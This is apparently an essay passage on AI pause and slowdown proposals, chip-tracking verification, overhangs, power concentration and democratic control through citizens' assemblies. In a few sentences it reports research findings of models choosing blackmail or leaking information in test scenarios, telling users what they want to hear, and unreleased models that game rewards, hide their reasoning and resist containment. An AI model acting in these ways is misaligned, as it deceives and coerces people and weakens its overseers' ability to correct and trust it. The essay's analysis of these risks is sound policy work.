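Safety research can also discourage people from building AGI. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) raised the possibility that as more researchers joined the field, they would realise how dangerous AGI was and put less effort into building it, as had happened, at least for a time, with chemical and biological weapons and human cloning. Ten years later, many safety researchers want a pause, but companies put far more money and effort into building AI than they did in 2016. The research has changed many safety researchers' minds but has so far had less effect on the people who decide what to build.

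Some findings are direct evidence against building more powerful models with today's methods. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour, even though they were better at ordinary customer-service tasks. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and had more knowledge that could help someone make weapons. These results are measurements, whereas risk compensation in AI is still mostly a prediction. But they come from artificial tests of models that are now at least a year old, and a tendency across models doesn't prove that the next one will be worse.

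Such results also undermine the idea that models will become safer as they improve, without separate work on safety. A company can reassure the public by citing the benchmarks on which more capable models are safer, while a critic can cite those on which they are less safe. Government officials need both sets of results, and would not have either without safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term "safety range" for the levels of capability that existing safety methods can handle. Alignment research extends this range. Evaluation, which makes up much of safety research, shows when new models are about to exceed it and developers need to hold back. A race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and gives companies a reason to move staff from safety to competing with their rivals.

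The two kinds of research therefore carry different risks of helping to build AGI. Work that extends the safety range can be commercially valuable, so a developer may use it to go further. A test that shows a model is dangerous gives the developer nothing to sell, although it may show engineers what to fix. Such findings led OpenAI to slow its release of Astra, but OpenAI decided for itself how to respond to them. To make that decision instead, a government would need tests of this kind to know when a model had crossed a legal limit, and the power to enforce that limit.

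## Delaying or stopping development

Anyone designing a legal limit on AI development has to decide what it covers, who imposes it, how to check that developers comply, and what would end it. People who support "a pause" often give very different answers, and some only want governments to be able to order one later. Five proposals made between 2023 and 2026 illustrate these differences.

### From an open letter to a draft treaty

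About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories didn't stop voluntarily. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, but they didn't explain how, or how to tell in advance whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

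The institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for governments to ban superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can develop it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The ban would have no end date, which makes it a halt rather than a pause. Tens of thousands of people signed, probably in part because such a short text gave them little to disagree about.

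A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supplied many of the missing details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. A coalition led by the United States and China would:

- ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,
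- approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,
- locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep every large group of them in monitored facilities,
- prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

Smaller training runs would need no permission, and people could go on using today's safe applications. The limit is still strict enough to rule out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the permitted computing. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and could sanction those that refused. As a last resort, it would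 disrupt their projects.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a better ending, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In the meantime, companies keep improving their models, but slowly and in public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The major powers also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. *AI 2040* recommends this course but doesn't predict that governments will take it.

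Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six, wants companies to publish "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders could check a company's research without being able to copy its product. He also told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". This is consistent with the scenario, in which superintelligence comes slowly but the economy changes faster than it ever has, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

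*Pacing the Frontier*, also from July 2026, is the most modest of the five. Its 1,386 signatories, all employees of AI companies, want the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They say that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help make it common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. He would like the companies to start designing ways to do this themselves before the government gets involved.

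| Proposal | What it limits | Who acts | How anyone checks | What ends it | Slow down now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | Training beyond GPT-4 | Laboratories, or else governments | Unspecified | Six months or more pass | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Developing superintelligence | Unspecified | Unspecified | Scientific consensus and public support | Yes, for work aimed at superintelligence |
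| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Large training runs and some research | The US and China, then others | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Developers can proceed safely | As soon as governments agree |
| *AI 2040* (2026) | The pace of progress | The US and China, then others | Public research and verification | Very high confidence in alignment | As soon as governments agree |
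| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | Nothing yet | The US government, with others | With tools that don't exist yet | Nothing to end | No |

Signing the last of these is therefore poor evidence that someone wants a pause. Dario Amodei signed it, and on 30 November he wrote that he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

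The proposals also differ on whether to allow AGI. MIRI's researchers want development to stop before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow AGI as long as nobody went further, and in *AI 2040* companies build AI as good as top human experts years before superintelligence. Cremer and Kemp complained that the field does not recommend stopping AGI, but even many present-day campaigners for delay don't ask for that. None of the five proposals would rule out superintelligence forever.

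### Counting chips

Someone who wanted to break an agreement could misreport what goes on in a known data centre or build a secret one. Inspectors would have to guard against both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of tracking chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Countries could start doing this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in. Alternatively, chips could contain a mechanism that proves their location remotely, which would be less intrusive but require more advanced technology.

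Inspectors need to know how chips are used as well as where they are, because the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. MIRI's researchers propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access at first, while developing tamper-resistant mechanisms to distinguish the two uses. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

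A rough calculation shows why 16 is a sensible number. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, above which a run needs approval, but two years to reach the outright ban at 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone trying to cheat would need many such groups working together, and each extra site would increase the risk of exposure through a whistleblower or an unusual electricity bill.

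Algorithms are much harder to police. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for any given capability to a third each year. After four years, a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could achieve what now takes about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. MIRI's researchers would therefore restrict research as well as chips, and check compliance partly by interviewing scientists. The restrictions on research are the least convincing part of the plan, because a good idea is easy to hide. The growing use of AI to do AI research may help a little, since such research needs a lot of chips. But it also means that a small group that hid some chips could do more with them.

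According to the draft, it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but progress in AI could make it less effective. The limits would probably have to be lower today.

### Safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint

Joe Carlsmith's account of AI safety is useful for deciding whether delay competes with alignment research. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that people need in order to develop advanced AI safely:

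- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

Alignment research contributes to safety progress, dangerous-capability tests contribute to risk evaluation, and a pause uses capability restraint. Each of these three abilities is much less useful without the others. Tests achieve little if nobody can act on the results, and without tests, officials who can stop training won't know when to do so. If nobody made progress on safety during a halt, resuming development after twenty years would be no safer than continuing would have been at the start.

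Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people often miss the simplest argument for restraint, which is that safety work takes time even if AI does most of it. In Carlsmith's view, opponents of restraint who admit that humanity might in some realistic situations survive only by slowing down are in effect planning to die in those situations. An opponent could answer that the means of slowing down would create even greater dangers. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously, and is most confident about the case for "building the brakes", meaning having the option to slow down if the evidence gets worse. *Pacing the Frontier* recommends much the same thing.

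Campaigning for delay competes with alignment research for staff and money, though probably less than people fear. Suppose 100 people work on making AGI safe and AGI is five years away. If they all do alignment research, they will complete 500 years of work. If 20 of them campaign for delay instead, the other 80 will need six and a quarter years to do as much, so the campaign makes up for the lost research if it delays AGI by an average of 15 months. With five campaigners, just over three months would be enough. Many campaigners are lawyers or organisers who would never have done alignment research, so their work takes nothing away from it.

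More time also has an advantage over more staff, because when one experiment depends on the results of another, hiring more people doesn't make the first one finish sooner.

A badly designed halt could still hinder safety research. MIRI's researchers say their restrictions would be narrow, but inspectors would have to decide which research "advances toward" superintelligence, and methods that make a model more obedient often make it more useful too. Under such rules, developers might never have got permission for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

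Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to organise between countries because an international body that judged whether a model was safe would probably need to see algorithms that companies and governments want to keep secret. Countries could start with a halt and work out how to approve further steps later, but they may have little time to do so if some development continues despite it.

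MIRI's draft starts with a halt, whereas *AI 2040* depends on approving further development almost from the beginning. The main argument for gradual progress is that the deal may not last. One of the scenario's authors puts the chance that it would dissolve or lose much of its force within five years at roughly 35–40%. If the deal failed after three years of gradual progress, researchers would have had three years' help from better AI, whereas a halt of the same length would have left them with only today's models. People who prefer the halt reply that "don't train new models" is a much easier rule to follow than one that requires a long series of fine judgements about what is safe, any of which might be wrong. They seem to have the better argument as long as researchers have no agreed way to confirm that a model is aligned.

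### Working without newer models

One practical objection is that researchers can't study the alignment of systems that don't exist. Anthropic has long given this as a reason for building frontier models. Bostrom's calculations favour a pause just after AGI arrives, partly because he expects research to go fastest then.

This objection was more persuasive in 2023. Companies now have unreleased models that game their rewards, hide their reasoning and are hard to contain. Nobody has fixed these problems, so a ban on larger training runs would leave researchers plenty to do, and it could even give them more help. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that companies that pause should move their capability researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them.

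Some failures may appear only in models more capable than today's, but that is at most a reason to build such models in small steps, with long intervals between steps. If the fear is that a safety method will work on every system until the first one smarter than its overseers, building that system is a terrible way to test the method.

### Less careful rivals

MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A short lead is a serious problem if alignment takes long. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and that this probably requires an international agreement. He suspects that Amodei is counting on a domestic slowdown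 to be enough.

In the autumn of 2026 this objection became a dispute about whether companies should stop on their own. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the position that companies and countries worried about AI should stop even if their rivals carry on, and that worried employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's case against it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. On this account, Alexander would most like a global pause but doesn't expect one. He therefore wants the more careful companies to keep their lead, rather than lose it by stopping now, so that they can use it to make superintelligence safe just before their rivals reach it.

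The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), arguing that safety measures are expensive, so only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused, he argues, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which makes it much easier to leave a pause until later. Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that it has no influence on his views.

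A company with a six-month lead can pause for about six months before it falls behind, whether it pauses now or at the last moment. The advantage of waiting is that the company will have a more dangerous model to study. But thieves might steal the model's weights, rivals might speed up in response, and the company might not recognise the last moment. It would also have to stop when the commercial reward for continuing was greatest.

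Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Alexander's plan on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys hurry to build something dangerous before the bad guys can. He uses Alexander's own earlier writing against the plan, arguing that honest debate works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas racing works equally well for both. If everyone followed the rule "race if you trust yourself", nearly everyone would race. Buterin claims only medium confidence, and a company could reply that some developers are more careful than others. But it would need evidence that outsiders could check, since every company believes it is one of the careful ones.

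Irving's proposal avoids much of the dispute. A company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too. It defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, invites others to join and help tighten the definition, and resumes training if they don't. In that case, it has lost a few months at most and found out whether its rivals meant what they said about wanting to slow down.

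Irving points out that, contrary to what Alexander's readers might think, it isn't necessarily easier to get a company to promise "we will stop if you do". The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies seldom do. Irving's own plan has a milder version of this problem, because somebody has to decide when the others have failed to follow. Even so, the argument that careful companies should never stop first is much weaker against a pause they can cancel.

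Lifland wants the United States to do something similar. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the Chinese government was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to discuss the problem. In September 2026, fears of a catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments to restraint, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. According to analysts quoted in ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the two countries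 share the risk, but competition looms.

An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown might be harder to agree on than the Cold War's treaties on nuclear weapons. Those treaties took years, even though the superpowers already had satellites that could count missile silos. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also expects competing incentives to make a slowdown unlikely. Even if agreement is unlikely, it makes sense to try for it while preparing for failure, particularly if a failed attempt would mean losing only a few months.

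### Stockpiled hardware

Another objection is that a pause on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, developers would have eight times as much computing power after a three-year pause as before it. They could then jump straight to a far more capable model without having studied any models in between. Writers on AI call this build-up an overhang.

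The halt would not make that model arrive any earlier, because without it developers would have had at least as many chips by then. The harm comes from skipping the models in between, which governments could prevent by raising the limit on training gradually. They could also limit the number of chips. MIRI's draft already includes measures to track new chip production and control exports of chipmaking equipment. Some supporters of delay would mainly restrict the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue.

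Carlsmith has a different worry about overhangs, which is that society might have to absorb several years of progress at once. But society is already struggling to keep up, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) starts from the observation that most institutions, including governments, can't. A delay gives these institutions time to catch up if they know what they are preparing for, and helping them know this is one advantage of the public research in *AI 2040*.

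### Would anyone start again?

Other critics fear the opposite, that a pause would lead companies to stop buying chips and never start again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that only two things drive AI progress, Moore's law (the steady improvement in computer chips) and rising investment, which depends on momentum and market mood. The post argues that a pause would break this momentum and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. It reverses a well-known slogan into "if no one builds it, everyone dies", because wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

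Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace (2026) had argued almost the reverse in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks there is a low risk that people would stop AI development and then not resume for an extremely long time, because they won't forget about AI if it is so valuable. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anybody put it out for fear of never getting warm again. She suspects that people who fear a permanent stop think their own generation is far more capable of acting than later ones will be. In her view, stopping too much matters far less than failing to stop dangerous AI soon.

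On investment, wolajacy's own premises support Grace. Suppose a pause made training budgets fall by 99% and they never recovered. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the smaller budgets would buy as much computing as today's after about 13 years, even if algorithms didn't improve. Funding for AI also collapsed in the 1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, and recovered both times. A 13-year delay would be a terrible loss to people whom AI-assisted medicine might have saved, but it wouldn't be permanent. And if investment did collapse, few companies would be stockpiling chips, so critics can't expect the same pause to cause both problems in full.

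Laws are a more plausible route to a permanent stop than markets, because laws can outlast the reasons for them. American regulators, for example, kept their ban on strep A vaccine trials for decades. Governments could make a halt expire unless they renewed it, but a distracted legislature might then let it lapse while AI was still dangerous.

How much a small chance of permanence matters depends on how dangerous AI is. Take someone who thinks that a future without superintelligence would be worth almost nothing. If the risk of catastrophe is *r* without a pause and *s* after one, that person should accept the pause as long as the chance *q* that it becomes permanent satisfies:

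*q* < (*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*)

If a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it is worthwhile only if *q*, the chance of never getting superintelligence, is below about 5%. If it would cut the risk from 50% to 25%, the person should accept a *q* of up to one in three. Irving puts the danger at about 50%, while wolajacy has a "moderate" risk in mind, so they could agree about how governments behave and still disagree about a pause. Anyone who thinks life without superintelligence could be good should tolerate a higher *q* than the formula gives.

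### Who holds the brakes

Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it would concentrate power, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Enforcement requires someone to track chips, enter data centres, question scientists and punish cheats. Under MIRI's draft, the executive council overseeing this would begin with two members, one of them an authoritarian state. Some opponents of a pause think global enforcement would increase the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Green-lighting adds to the problem because the body that decides when AI is safe enough would also decide who gets to build it. Carlsmith also fears that a poorly planned effort could lose ground to authoritarian governments or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

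Advocates of delay reply that the alternative concentrates power even more. *AI 2040* predicts that if companies win the race and align their systems, a tiny group, or possibly one person, will control the world's only superintelligences for some months. MIRI's researchers admit that their proposed agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarians, but think there would be fewer than on the present course. These predictions are reasonable, though they compare an untried regime with technology that doesn't exist yet.

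The plans handle the danger differently. *AI 2040* spreads power by making research public and letting dozens of companies catch up, but anyone with a secret data centre could use that research too. MIRI's draft keeps new research from would-be cheats but requires more policing. It also requires only a few parties to agree to rule changes so that the council can respond quickly, which leaves most of the world living under limits it didn't set. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence would add a different check by keeping the ban until the public, as well as scientists, agreed to lift it.

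## Putting development under democratic control

Most plans for slowing AI would leave the decision to a few governments or companies, but Cremer and Kemp think the people who bear the risk should make it. They follow Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, who considers a decision democratic if a large and varied group of people discuss it and then settle it with equal power, for instance by majority vote. An opinion poll doesn't meet this definition because it involves no discussion, and an expert panel doesn't because nobody outside it gets a vote.

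Procedures can be more or less democratic. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels", with milestones for organisations that want to make their decisions about AI more legitimate.

Regulation by an elected government is only partly democratic in this sense. Citizens have equal votes, but they elect representatives who deal with hundreds of other issues, so a government can ignore what a majority wants on AI for years. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas argue that holding powerful AI companies to account is too important to leave to the companies' own boards or to slow state regulators.

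Companies have also consulted the public without giving it a vote. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public views on AI. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, which made its answers less biased in some areas. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* objects that the companies choose the questions and treat the answers as advice. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* compares OpenAI's programme to market research, because the programme had no connection to decisions about which models to release.

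"Democratising AI" can also mean letting more people use it. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, but using a product gives people no say in whether its maker builds a more powerful one. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) points out that the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure it runs on, and can change the rules for using it without asking anyone.

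### Why ask everyone?

Cremer and Kemp give three arguments for democratic control, one of which is about fairness. Avoiding extinction and choosing a long-term future are projects for the whole species, so anyone who leaves out some people's views needs a compelling reason. This argument would hold even if experts made slightly better decisions than the public.

Their second argument is that varied groups make better decisions. It relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who published a well-known computer simulation in 2004. It works roughly like this:

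1. There are 2,000 possible solutions to a problem, arranged in a circle, each with a random score between 0 and 100.
2. Each simulated problem-solver has a search rule made of three numbers, such as 2, 7 and 11. It looks that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher score, and stops when none of its three numbers leads to an improvement.
3. Hong and Page rank the solvers by the average score at which they stop.
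4. A team of the ten best solvers then competes with a team of ten random ones. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the score.

The random team did better by about two points out of 100. The best solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places, whereas somebody on the random team could usually find a better solution. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random team will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individuals.

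The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), arguing that the theorem's conditions almost contain its conclusion. They guarantee that for every answer except the best, someone in the crowd can improve on it, so a large enough random team can't fail. The "best" team, meanwhile, consists of copies of a single solver. In 2019 the philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues reran the simulation with less random scores, so that good solutions tended to be near other good ones. Skill was then more useful on new problems, and the team of top performers could win.

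The simulation also leaves out two things that make decisions about AGI difficult. Its solvers all agree on which solutions are better, and they can see the score of any solution they examine. The public disagrees about what a good future is, and neither the public nor the experts can look up whether a plan for aligning superintelligence would work. Hong and Page's result is therefore a decent reason for a research field to recruit people who think differently, which Cremer and Kemp also want, but a weak reason to expect a public vote on AGI to produce the right answer.

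Cremer and Kemp's third argument is that democracy limits the harm that extreme ideas can do. Voters are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill many of them, or to sacrifice a billion living people to make a distant techno-utopian future slightly more likely. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and make war less likely. In surveys, the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change.

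But a safeguard against extreme measures may also block a halt to AGI development, which many people would consider extreme. When Taiwan held an assembly on AI-generated scams in 2024, members met online in groups of ten, and a proposal went forward only if everyone in the group could live with it. Tang, Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs, says this rule stopped the most drastic proposals from advancing. If one person in five couldn't live with a halt and members were assigned to groups at random, only about 11% of groups (0.8<sup>10</sup>) would have no objector. The rest would reject the halt unless their objectors changed their minds.

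### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do in the name of preventing extinction. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to support a national surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp cite a study in which governments that used more emergency provisions after natural disasters also had more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. The study is suggestive, but governments may also use more emergency powers when a disaster is going badly in ways that the severity figures don't reflect.

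Their main example from the field is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. One remedy he discusses is for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could stop anyone building such an invention. Cremer and Kemp think that this surveillance would be very useful to an aspiring autocrat, and that the obvious alternative is to stop developing the dangerous technology.

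A strictly enforced halt has some of the same dangers. The inspections in MIRI's draft treaty would be much less intrusive than putting cameras on everyone, since few people own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. But they might become more intrusive over time. If better algorithms cut the computing power developers need by two-thirds each year, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to stay as strict. MIRI's researchers hope to prevent this by restricting research, but that would mean policing what scientists work on.

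Racing to build AGI encourages emergency powers too. Cremer and Kemp write that nuclear weapons greatly increased American military secrecy, although it is doubtful that the secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading. A government that thought its rival was close to AGI would have similar reasons for secrecy. Cremer and Kemp's warning is therefore a better reason to improve a halt than to reject it. A treaty could make enforcement powers expire unless legislatures renewed them, and let courts hear complaints from people inspectors had investigated. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to deliberate, and judge afterwards whether they stayed within those limits.

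### What the public says it wants

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026. In each, a majority thought AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Too slow, or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 6% |
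| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 7% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | 5% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 8% |
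| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% | 1% |

The wording makes a large difference. Quinnipiac found 22 points more support for stopping or slowing down than CBS had found about a week earlier, and sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. The most likely explanation is the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people both a reason to stop and a time when development could resume. The difference was greatest for stopping, which 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted but only 12% of CBS's did. Among Republicans, the majority view changes with the wording. Between 54% and 59% said AI was moving too fast in the three polls that asked this and reported results by party, but only 41% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop.

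People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to stop it. None of the five questions mentioned AGI, competition with China, or medical treatments that a slowdown might delay.

Some polls from 2025 asked people to weigh safety against speed. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults that spring, and 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. In the autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence at the time, so its choice of question deserves some suspicion. The 64% also combines people who want to wait with people who never want superhuman AI, and the two groups would disagree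 about when a halt should end.

*Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) describes polls as only broad indicators of how people would judge particular proposals. This would be a problem for the Statement on Superintelligence, which would keep a ban in place until the public strongly supported lifting it. Governments would have to agree on the exact question beforehand, as they do with a referendum.

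### Assemblies that have met

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear from experts, discuss an issue for several days and vote on recommendations. Several assemblies have already considered AI.

In 2025, a citizens' assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI, after a survey of 734 others. According to EPFL's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the members focused on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, and wanted AI to remain a "good servant". They also said, in EPFL's report on the assembly, that AI may be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

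In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they put in more than 1,000 hours of work in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

Taiwan's 2024 assembly had the clearest effect on the law. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent adverts that used deepfakes, and then, according to Tang, chose 447 people who resembled the wider population. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Tang says the assembly met in March, draft laws followed in May, and all of them had passed by July. Tang adds that deepfake adverts then disappeared from social media in Taiwan. This is an organiser's account, and the laws may have worked for reasons unrelated to the assembly, but it shows that public deliberation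 can lead to legislation within four months.

These assemblies considered how to use AI or limit its misuse, not whether anyone should build a more powerful kind. Tang says that people in Taiwan talk about the fraud they are experiencing now, not future extinction risk. The assemblies are good evidence that ordinary people can learn about AI and agree on sensible rules for it. They are much weaker evidence about how people would decide whether to build AGI, a question on which experts disagree about the basic facts and some of the richest companies in the world have a stake in the answer.

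### Landemore's global assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang propose a global assembly. They start by explaining why nobody slows down, and describe the AI race as a "stag hunt" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a much smaller meal, but would do so only after losing faith in the others.

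Some invented payoffs show how much depends on trust.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

If you think your rival will hold back with probability *q*, your expected payoff is 3*q* if you hold back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* if you race. Holding back is the better choice if *q* is above one half. Anything that raised trust from 40% to 60% could stop the race without forcing anyone to hold back.

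Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the danger thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

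The argument depends on whether each side values a shared slowdown more than winning. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would always be the better choice, however much the sides trusted each other. President Trump, explaining in September why he rejected calls for a slowdown, said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who believes this isn't playing a stag hunt, so an assembly would have to change his mind about the value of winning as well as about whether he can trust his rivals.

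Tang has recommended choosing the members by lottery. An assembly of 1,000 people with seats in proportion to population would have roughly 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. In an earlier talk, Tang said that random groups of 1,000 and of 10,000 tend to reach the same conclusions, so there is little need for more than 1,000 members. Much smaller assemblies are less reliable. If 45% of the public favours a proposal, an assembly of 40 random people will have a majority in favour about one time in five, by luck. With 1,000 people, this would happen less than one time in a thousand. Tang admits that most people would still never get an invitation, and wants local meetings to contribute ideas to the assembly.

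As for its power, Landemore described a plan the month before, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It has three stages:

- AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft statement within months.
- People would then debate the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a final global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier results.

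The result would be a constitution for AI with no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Countries or companies that ignored it could lose access to joint safety research and favourable arrangements for buying chips.

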